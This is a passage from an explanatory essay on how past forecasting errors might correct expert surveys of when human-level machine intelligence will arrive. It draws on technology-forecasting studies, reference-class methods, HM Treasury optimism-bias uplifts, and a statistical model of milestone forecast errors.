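Scoring her forecasts for single tasks wouldn't reveal this mistake, because each of those forecasts is unbiased. There is some evidence that survey respondents make this mistake, since in 2016 they expected HLMI ten years before the automation of AI researchers.

The same habit can also produce different errors at different ranges. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, discuss how people stretch a short-range probability over a longer period. If an event has the same chance *f* in every period, its chance of happening within *T* periods is

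*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

If an event's chance of happening stays constant over time, someone who gives it a 20% chance in the next five years should give it 67% over 25 years. Someone who adds the chances for the five periods gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 20%. All three have the same five-year record. Tetlock and colleagues describe underestimating how fast risk adds up as a well-replicated tendency, which would make long-range AI forecasts too late. ESPAI respondents don't obviously do this. In 2023, those who stated probabilities gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within 40, more than the 34% that a constant chance would imply.

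A more awkward problem is that people may disagree about whether HLMI has arrived. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

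If machines satisfy a loose reading of HLMI in 2036 and a strict one in 2054, the latest ESPAI forecast has a factor of 0.67 on the first reading and 1.67 on the second. Nobody can use the task record to predict the respondents' error on HLMI until someone chooses a reading. Naming a judge in advance settles the dispute, as the 2022 tournament did for artificial general intelligence by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. But such a forecast is partly about the judge's psychology, as the footnoted version of Muehlhauser's review, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, points out.

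Progress can also change speed after the record ends. Suppose respondents in 2024 expect the remaining work to take 18 years, and for the first five years it goes 1.5 times as fast as they expected. A reviewer finds that the work took 0.67 times as long as predicted, and so moves the forecast from 2042 to 2036. Progress then drops to half the expected speed. The remaining work, which respondents thought would take 10.5 years, takes 21, and HLMI arrives in 2050. The reviewer measured the early error correctly, but the correction moved the forecast further from the actual date.

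### Long-range forecasts of other technologies

Forecasts about other technologies are old enough to provide the long-range record that AI lacks. Muehlhauser looked for that record because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead, but he found very little. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to show whether their questions had been hard. The people who ran even the most prominent exercises seem never to have checked the forecasts, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

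He also commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, choosing researchers whose earlier work he considered unusually transparent. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a given year, so someone who correctly said in 1970 that a technology would be in use in 2000 could be marked wrong because it had first appeared in 1980. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

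ESPAI avoids some of these faults because its respondents give probabilities and AI Impacts repeats the questions. But AI Impacts pays respondents for taking part rather than for accuracy, and HLMI has no obvious baseline.

The earlier work, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. In the project's larger round, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

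Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of their forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors, with a margin of six years for a 20-year forecast and 18 months for a five-year one. Under the same rule, the forecast from the latest ESPAI round would succeed if HLMI arrived between about 2037 and 2047.

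These failures suggest a wide range of dates. They don't suggest shifting the dates earlier or later, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. If the correction factors for long-range forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1, then with a success rate of 14%, a 2023 forecast that gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2047 should give a 20% chance by about 2029 and an 80% chance by about 2130. The averaged ESPAI curve for 2023 reached those levels in 2031 and 2110, so it already allowed for errors of roughly this size. The calculation is crude because the even split between overestimates and underestimates covers forecasts of all lengths, and some of the events never happened.

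Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable conclusion. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade the statements they felt competent to judge from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. They compared this with two other long-range studies. In one, researchers predicted in 1981 which of 18 developments in mental health care would occur by 2011, and got 13 right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about one time in 20. In the other, Albright (2002), *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, a panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 for the last third of the century.

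| Forecasts | Horizon | Test of success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mental health care, 1981 | 30 years | Occurred or not, as predicted | 72% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 33 years | Judged good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | Exists by 2020 | 76% |

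Differences in scoring probably explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%. If a technology forecast in 1995 for 2020 had arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would have counted the forecast as correct, but under the 30% rule it would have failed because the technology came 15 years early. Their method can therefore identify forecasts that were too optimistic, but hardly any that were too pessimistic. They also left out technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them, which they call a profound limitation. On the other hand, they published their grades two years before the forecasts fell due, so they may have missed a few technologies that arrived in those last two years. Some forecasts on the list also nearly contradict each other, since one author expected laser weapons on aircraft by 2020 and another expected none.

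The studies agree that forecast accuracy varies by subject. The forecasts in Kott and Perconti's study had an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. About 80% of the 1967 forecasts for computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in the other fields. Albright suggests that computing was already following steady trends in cost and performance, which forecasters could extend.

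HLMI may be less predictable than other information technologies, because it includes physical work and there is no agreed measure of progress towards it to extrapolate. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when, which is the question experts answer in ESPAI.

Political forecasts provide the best evidence that people can forecast with skill decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues revisited questions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within five, ten and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of doing well. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports the scores as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to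 a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

The short-range results also gave some indication of the long-range ones. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise gave no early advantage. It is hard to tell which pattern AI fits. Across the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, although the experts did better on AI.

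A high AUC doesn't rule out bias, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Someone who gave 40% to every country that later acquired nuclear weapons and 30% to every country that didn't would have a perfect AUC of 1 while expecting far too many nuclear powers. AI researchers might likewise know which tasks AI will be able to do first and still be wrong by decades about when it will be able to do each one.

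### Accurate forecasters who disagree about the long run

If short-range accuracy carried over to long-range forecasts, one could find the people with the best records and adopt their dates for AI. The 2022 tournament partly tested this idea. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' views on risks to humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

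One reason may be that the two camps hardly disagreed about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Neither side changed its views much after four months of discussion. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions, because they depend on many more conditions than short-range forecasts do.

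The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 had a similar result for timing. On the benchmark questions, people who expected HLMI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 and those who expected it later had 0.059, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI notes that a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to HLMI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that HLMI is decades away. A benchmark score for a single year could not settle that disagreement.

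These comparisons measure differences between people, though, while a correction adjusts for the error they share. If every participant had a factor of 0.5 at both short and long range, the shared bias would carry over fully, yet short-range accuracy would have no correlation with long-range views. The tournament results are therefore a good reason not to adopt the most accurate forecasters' dates, but only weak evidence against shifting everyone's date by the same factor.

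### A bias that changed sign

Even a correction that worked for both short-range and long-range forecasts might not work for later ones. The ratio of actual to predicted time was 4 for the 1957 chess prediction, close to 1 for the 2016 milestone forecasts, and 0.38 for the domain experts' 2022 forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad. Applying the chess ratio to the 2022 forecast would have moved the predicted date from 2030 to 2054, when the true date was 2025.

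AI researchers may have become too cautious after decades of failed predictions, or their forecasting habits may have stayed much the same while AI began to progress faster than anyone foresaw. Forecast horizons help to separate these explanations because they show what people expected, regardless of what happened next.

Experts seem to have become more cautious between the 1960s and 1972. The founders' boldest predictions had horizons of 10 to 30 years, while the median respondent in Michie's poll gave 50 years.

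An unforeseen change in the pace of progress is a better explanation than growing caution for forecasters' underestimates after 2016. Respondents to the 2022 survey expected a shorter wait for HLMI and for the median milestone than respondents in 2016 had, yet AI reached several milestones sooner than they expected. Superforecasters mostly had no career in AI to make them wary of it, but they underestimated progress even more than the domain experts did. Some tournament participants may still have been cautious because they knew the field's history.

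If experts erred because they are habitually too cautious, the habit would probably persist for a while, so a correction factor measured in 2022 would still be useful for forecasts about 2042. An error caused by a change in the pace of progress would last only until forecasters noticed the change. If the latest respondents have already allowed for the new pace, the 2022 factor no longer applies to them, and a slowdown would make their forecasts too optimistic.

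The comparison between eras is also flawed, because most of the founders' forecasts were about general intelligence decades ahead, while most of those scored since 2022 are about narrow tests within a few years. The sign of the error may have changed partly because the questions did. Chess and the Olympiad are a fairer comparison, since both are narrow contests that forecasters expected AI to win within about ten years. The sign changed there too, but that is only one case from each period.

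Nobody can score an 18-year forecast made in 2022 until 2040. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use those questions to compare accuracy at five to eight years with accuracy at shorter range.

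## Estimating a correction and applying it to a current survey

Nobody can check the ESPAI's 2042 date for years, but publishers and builders regularly find out how far off their forecasts were. People in those fields have worked out ways to use past errors to correct new forecasts. The same methods could in principle correct the ESPAI date, if there were enough past cases to learn from.

### Corrections for books and buildings

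The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report that became a paper in 1979, set out a five-step procedure for correcting an expert's estimate. Their main example is a publisher guessing how many copies a new book will sell. She starts by choosing a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and finds that books in it sell 4,000 copies on average. From what she knows about this particular book, she guesses 12,000. She then judges how well such guesses predict sales. If she could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, the correlation between her guesses and actual sales is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Finally, she keeps only that fraction of the distance between her guess and the average:

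4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

If her guesses had nothing to do with sales, the correlation would be zero and she should predict 4,000 for every book.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that late projects came from the same neglect of past cases. A builder plans around the details of the job and overlooks the chance that at least one of many unlikely problems will occur. They suggested asking how long similar projects usually take. They thought that adding some slack rarely helps enough, because the planner stays too close to the original figure. They had not tested their suggestion systematically.

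The British government applies a version of this idea to public projects. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, commissioned the consultancy Mott MacDonald to compare plans with results for 50 large projects from the previous 20 years. Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) found that conventionally procured projects overran by an average of 17% on construction time and 47% on capital cost. It defined optimism bias as the overrun divided by the estimate, so a 17% overrun corresponds to a correction factor of 1.17.

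HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* turned the results into standard uplifts, which planners add to their estimates:

| Type of project | Added to construction time | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 200% |

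These are starting values for projects in early planning. A specialist hospital that planners expect to take 28 months gets a 39% uplift, to 39 months. Planners can argue for less if they have dealt with some of the usual causes of delay, for example by hiring contractors who have built such a hospital before. In HM Treasury's example, such measures reduce the estimate to 36 months. Planners must have clear evidence for the reduction, and someone independent should verify it. The claim that ESPAI respondents have already learned from ChatGPT is a similar argument for a smaller correction, but nobody has measured how much of their earlier error has gone.

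HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells public bodies to measure their own average forecast errors and to use the standard percentages only if they have no figures of their own. By that rule, a correction to the ESPAI should draw on the ESPAI's own record before the records of AI's founders or of superforecasters.

Even the building record is small, with fifty projects spread over six types, or about eight per type. The Department for Transport later commissioned Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which added past cases for each type of project and estimates from earlier planning stages. The bias can also change over time. Mott MacDonald found that overruns had become smaller in recent years and attributed this to better management.

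HM Treasury's 54% uplift for equipment, a category that includes "leading edge projects", would move the ESPAI forecast from 2042 to 2052. But that uplift applies to the time between signing a contract and delivering a specified product. HLMI has no such contract, and most of the researchers surveyed are not promising to build it.

Kahneman and Tversky recognised that some questions have little or no relevant record. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, a question similar to the date of HLMI. For some such problems, they suggested predicting a different quantity. For example, the costs of developing two unrelated products may have little in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can be comparable. Likewise, the correction factor can be compared across AI milestones as different as folding laundry and proving theorems.

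### A model for milestones

Suppose respondents expect a milestone to take *h* years and it actually takes *t* years. A simple model of their errors is

log(*t*/*h*) = *b* + *e*,

where *b* is the bias common to all milestones and *e* is the error particular to this one. The correction factor is exp(*b*), so a *b* of zero means no bias and a *b* of 0.41 means a factor of 1.5. With logarithms, taking twice as long as forecast and taking half as long are errors of the same size. Assume also that *e* follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of *σ*.

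To estimate *b*, we look for the value that makes the whole record most probable. If AI has reached a milestone, its date tells us *t*, and the milestone contributes the height of the bell curve at its error:

(1/*σ*) · *φ*((log(*t*/*h*) − *b*)/*σ*).

If AI has not reached the milestone after *c* years, the observation is censored, and it contributes the probability of still waiting:

1 − *Φ*((log(*c*/*h*) − *b*)/*σ*).

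Here *φ* is the density of the standard bell curve and *Φ* is its cumulative probability. If the errors are independent, the likelihood of the record is the product of all these contributions.

If a milestone was forecast to take ten years and is still unmet after eight, that is mild evidence that the forecast was optimistic. With *σ* = 0.9, the chance that it would still be unmet is 85% if the true correction factor is 2, 60% if it is 1 and 30% if it is 0.5. An unmet milestone is much weaker evidence when the forecast was distant, such as the 2016 respondents' 35-year forecast for the Putnam contest. The chance that this milestone would still be unmet after 6.5 years, as it was in early 2023, is over 99% with a factor of 2 and 86% with a factor of 0.5.

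A single milestone reached exactly on time is also weak evidence. With the same *σ*, that outcome is only about 1.3 times as probable with no bias as with a true factor of 2.

The invented example of five milestones, each forecast to take ten years, shows the benefit of including unmet milestones. After eight years, AI had reached two of the five, and the reviewer who counted only those two got an average factor of 0.55. With *σ* set at 0.5, the model also includes the three unmet milestones and gives 0.88. This is close to 0.90, the geometric mean of all five factors once AI has reached every milestone.

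The model can also handle uncertain dates. If a task became feasible at some point between 2021 and 2023, the model uses the probability that it arrived in that interval. But the model cannot include a task that AI could already do when the survey asked about it. It also assumes that every milestone will eventually be reached, so an impossible one would keep pushing its estimate of the experts' bias towards optimism.

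### Why 32 milestones are not 32 tests

The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks, but multiplying their contributions together would greatly overstate the evidence, because a single advance, ChatGPT, determined the outcomes of several tasks at once.

If the errors on any two milestones have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average of *n* errors is

(*σ*²/*n*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Independent errors would give *σ*²/*n*. The correlated milestones are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

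*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This illustrative example assumes that *n* = 32, *r* = 0.3, *σ* = 0.9, and the estimated bias is exactly zero. The effective number is 32/10.3, or about 3.1. The standard error of *b* is 0.9/√3.1, or about 0.51, and the 90% range extends 1.645 standard errors either side of zero. Converting this range back from logarithms gives correction factors from 0.43 to 2.3. Multiplying the 18-year horizon of the 2024 survey by these factors gives dates from 2032 to 2066.

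The range depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Effective number | 90% range of the factor | Corrected 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.77 to 1.3 | 2038 to 2047 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.59 to 1.7 | 2035 to 2055 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.43 to 2.3 | 2032 to 2066 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.35 to 2.9 | 2030 to 2076 |

These are ranges for the corrected 50% date. The range of years in which HLMI might arrive is wider, because even a perfectly corrected forecast leaves a 50% chance that HLMI arrives after that date.

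The *σ* of 0.9 is a guess, but the respondents' own uncertainty suggests it is reasonable. For writing simple Python code, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within three years, 50% within ten and 90% within 20. If those forecasts were well calibrated, the gap between the 10% and 50% dates would imply a *σ* of about 0.94, and the gap between the 50% and 90% dates only 0.54, so 0.9 may be somewhat high.

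The correlation is much harder to estimate. Suppose each error is the sum of a shock that affects every milestone and an accident that affects only one. In a single survey, the shared shock moves every *log*(*t*/*h*) by the same amount, just as a bias would. The scatter among milestones therefore depends only on the separate accidents. A reviewer who estimated *r* from that scatter could conclude that the errors were independent when most of the error was shared.

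Adding milestones doesn't solve this, because with a correlation of 0.3 the effective number can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A survey of a thousand tasks would move the late end of the 2032–2066 range only about a year earlier. A second survey of 32 tasks from a period with an independent shock would help far more, narrowing the range to about 2034–2057. The ESPAI rounds of 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 don't provide four such periods, because respondents in all four were forecasting much the same stretch of progress in language models.

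The illustration also assumes more information than the real data provide, because it treats all 32 waits as known. Many of the real tasks are still unmet or in dispute, and an unmet task usually provides less information than one with a known completion date.

### Three corrections compared

A factor of 1.5 in either direction was the largest shift that Levermore tested, and AI Impacts estimated the selection bias among forecasters at around two decades. Applied to the latest ESPAI round, these corrections give very different dates:

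| Correction | Equivalent factor | 50% date | Standard errors from no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.67 | 2036 | 0.8 |
| None | 1 | 2042 | 0 |
| 1.5 times later | 1.5 | 2051 | 0.8 |
| 20 years added | 2.1 | 2062 | 1.5 |

The last column uses the standard error of 0.51 from the illustration. With an error that large, even a record that showed no bias at all would be compatible with all four dates, which span 26 years. Such a record would be only about 1.4 times as probable if there were truly no bias as it would be if the true factor were 1.5 in either direction. It would be about three times as probable as it would be if the true factor were the one equivalent to adding 20 years.

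Adding a fixed number of years is also a proportionally larger correction when the horizon is shorter. Adding twenty years would have multiplied the 45-year horizon of the 2016 round by 1.4. It multiplies the 18-year horizon of the latest round by 2.1, and would multiply a ten-year horizon in a future round by 3.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

The illustration assumed that the measured bias was zero. If the record had instead shown a factor of 1.5, moving the forecast all the way to 2051 would usually overcorrect, since part of the measured bias would probably be due to luck. The remedy resembles the publisher's correction, except that we now pull the estimated bias towards an average.

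We can reuse the formula for weighing a group's own error against the overall average. Here *τ* is the typical size of the bias we expect before looking at the record, and *s* is the standard error of the estimate, which allows for the correlation between milestones. If our best guess beforehand is no bias, we multiply the estimate by

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

With *τ* = 0.4, roughly a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and *s* = 0.51, the weight is 0.38:

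| Factor in the record | Date without shrinking | Factor after shrinking | Date after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2033 | 0.77 | 2038 |
| 0.67 | 2036 | 0.86 | 2039 |
| 1.5 | 2051 | 1.17 | 2045 |
| 2 | 2060 | 1.3 | 2047 |

Shrinking the measured factor greatly reduces disagreements between people who measure different factors. Factors of 0.5 and 2 lead to dates 27 years apart without shrinking and nine or ten years apart with it. Most of the shrinking is due to the correlation between the 32 milestones. If they were independent, the weight would be 0.86 and a measured factor of 1.5 would move the date to 2050.

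Shrinking corrects too little when the bias really is large. If the true factor were 0.4, the right date would be 2031, but the shrunken estimate would typically be near 2037. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated a similar objection, that their procedure would almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They replied that a forecaster can have a chance of catching exceptional cases only by wrongly identifying many ordinary ones as exceptional. This reply is convincing for a publisher with hundreds of books but less so for HLMI, which happens once and where predicting too late a date may do much more harm than predicting too early a one.

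Zero is also a debatable value to shrink towards. Someone who thinks AI researchers misjudge timelines as builders do could shrink towards the 17% overrun that Mott MacDonald measured. If the record showed no bias, this would move the date from 2042 to 2044. The effect is small here, but it comes entirely from the assumption, and a record this weak provides little data to correct it.

### Widening the forecast

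So far the calculation assumes that respondents have the same bias on HLMI as on narrow tasks. If that is uncertain, we can write the bias on HLMI as *b* + *d*, where *d* is the unknown difference between the two biases. When *d* is as likely to be positive as negative, it doesn't move the middle of the forecast, but its variance adds to that of *b* and widens the forecast.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2036, a 50% chance by 2042 and an 80% chance by 2051, a spread of about 0.5 on the log scale. Suppose also that milestone forecasts by people like her show a factor of 1.5, and that *d* has a standard deviation of 0.5 as well. After shrinking, her 50% date moves three years later, to 2045, and her 80% date moves 13 years later, to 2064. Her 20% date moves one year earlier, to 2035, even though her group's past forecasts were optimistic. The correction therefore gives someone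 preparing for an early arrival a reason to prepare slightly sooner.

The shift is even smaller if the narrow-task bias might not apply to HLMI at all. If it is equally likely to apply in full or not at all, the average correction on the log scale halves, and her 50% date moves to about 2043.

Kahneman and Tversky found that people's ranges are usually too narrow anyway. When people gave ranges they thought were 98% likely to contain the answer, the answer typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did much better at predicting the next day's temperature. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to making the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon seeing the result, which nobody gets to do with HLMI.

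They also gave a formula for how much narrower a range can be when the forecaster knows something about the individual case. Her range should be √(1 − *ρ*²) times as wide as the range for the whole reference class, where *ρ* is the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes. The publisher with a correlation of 0.6 should give a range 80% as wide as the range of sales for all similar books. With a correlation of 0.4, it should be 92% as wide. Moderate knowledge therefore justifies only a slightly narrower range, and an expert whose range is far narrower than the range for her reference class is probably overconfident.

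The averaged ESPAI curve needs less widening than one researcher's forecast. In the 2023 round it reached 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, a spread of about 1.4 on the log scale. Adding the same uncertainty about bias would raise that only to about 1.5. The curve may already include some of this uncertainty, because it averages people who disagree about how fast AI will progress, so widening it could count their disagreement twice.

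### What forecasters do in practice

Few people who use AI forecasts run calculations like these. 80,000 Hours adjusts informally and treats each group of experts differently. When it wrote its review, the leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence within two to five years. It judged that progress would probably be slower than that, "but maybe only by a few years", because these leaders have reasons to hype their work but also see the next generation of systems first. Adding three years to their forecasts multiplies them by between 1.6 and 2.5, which is a larger proportional adjustment than most of those proposed for the ESPAI.

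80,000 Hours adjusts in the opposite direction for AI researchers in general. It thinks they have historically been too pessimistic, and it expected them to give earlier dates if asked again in 2025. The ESPAI answers from December 2024, which AI Impacts had not yet published, did put HLMI five years earlier than the 2023 answers. However, 80,000 Hours gives no corrected date and is sceptical of the researchers' specific numbers in either direction.

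It puts some weight on all five groups it reviews instead of choosing the best one. The groups gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2026 (company leaders), 2027 (Metaculus), about 2029 (a team of superforecasters called Samotsvety), about 2032 (published researchers) and 2047 (the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament). With equal weights, the average date is 2032, though this is only a rough guide because the definitions differ. Leaving out the 2022 superforecasters, who answered before ChatGPT, moves the average nearly four years earlier. Including or excluding one group can therefore matter as much as correcting another.

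Other forecasters correct a model's inputs without changing its structure. Cotra's 2020 computing-power model, for example, gave a median of about 2050. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, analyses that use newer trends in models of this kind give central dates around 2030. Researchers can measure chip prices and spending every year, so they can find errors in these inputs long before HLMI arrives. But the same review points out that the link between computing power and general intelligence is an assumption, which better inputs don't test.

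The review, by the policy research organisation RAND, doesn't recommend any numerical correction. It argues that the field has too few resolved forecasts for calibration and that experts have no track record on general AI. It advises using forecasts to build scenarios and not optimising plans around a single date. RAND wants governments to plan for an early arrival of general AI without first agreeing how likely it is, as defence planners already do for a conflict over Taiwan. It also wants governments to name in advance the events that would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

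This approach suits decisions that can wait for evidence. For instance, RAND suggests that governments can adjust workforce policy once they see effects on jobs. The approach is less helpful to a government deciding how much to spend now on a scenario set in 2032 versus one set in 2066, because that decision requires at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is.

HM Treasury's method for cases like this is to work out the "switching value" at which a planner's decision would change. Suppose a government needs 12 years to build an inspection system for AI laboratories. If it starts in 2026, it will finish in 2038, 14 years after the latest ESPAI round. The corrected 50% date falls before 2038 only if the correction factor is below 14/18, or 0.78. On the illustrative figures, the factor could be anywhere from 0.43 to 2.3, so the government can't use the milestone record to determine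 whether its system would be ready in time.
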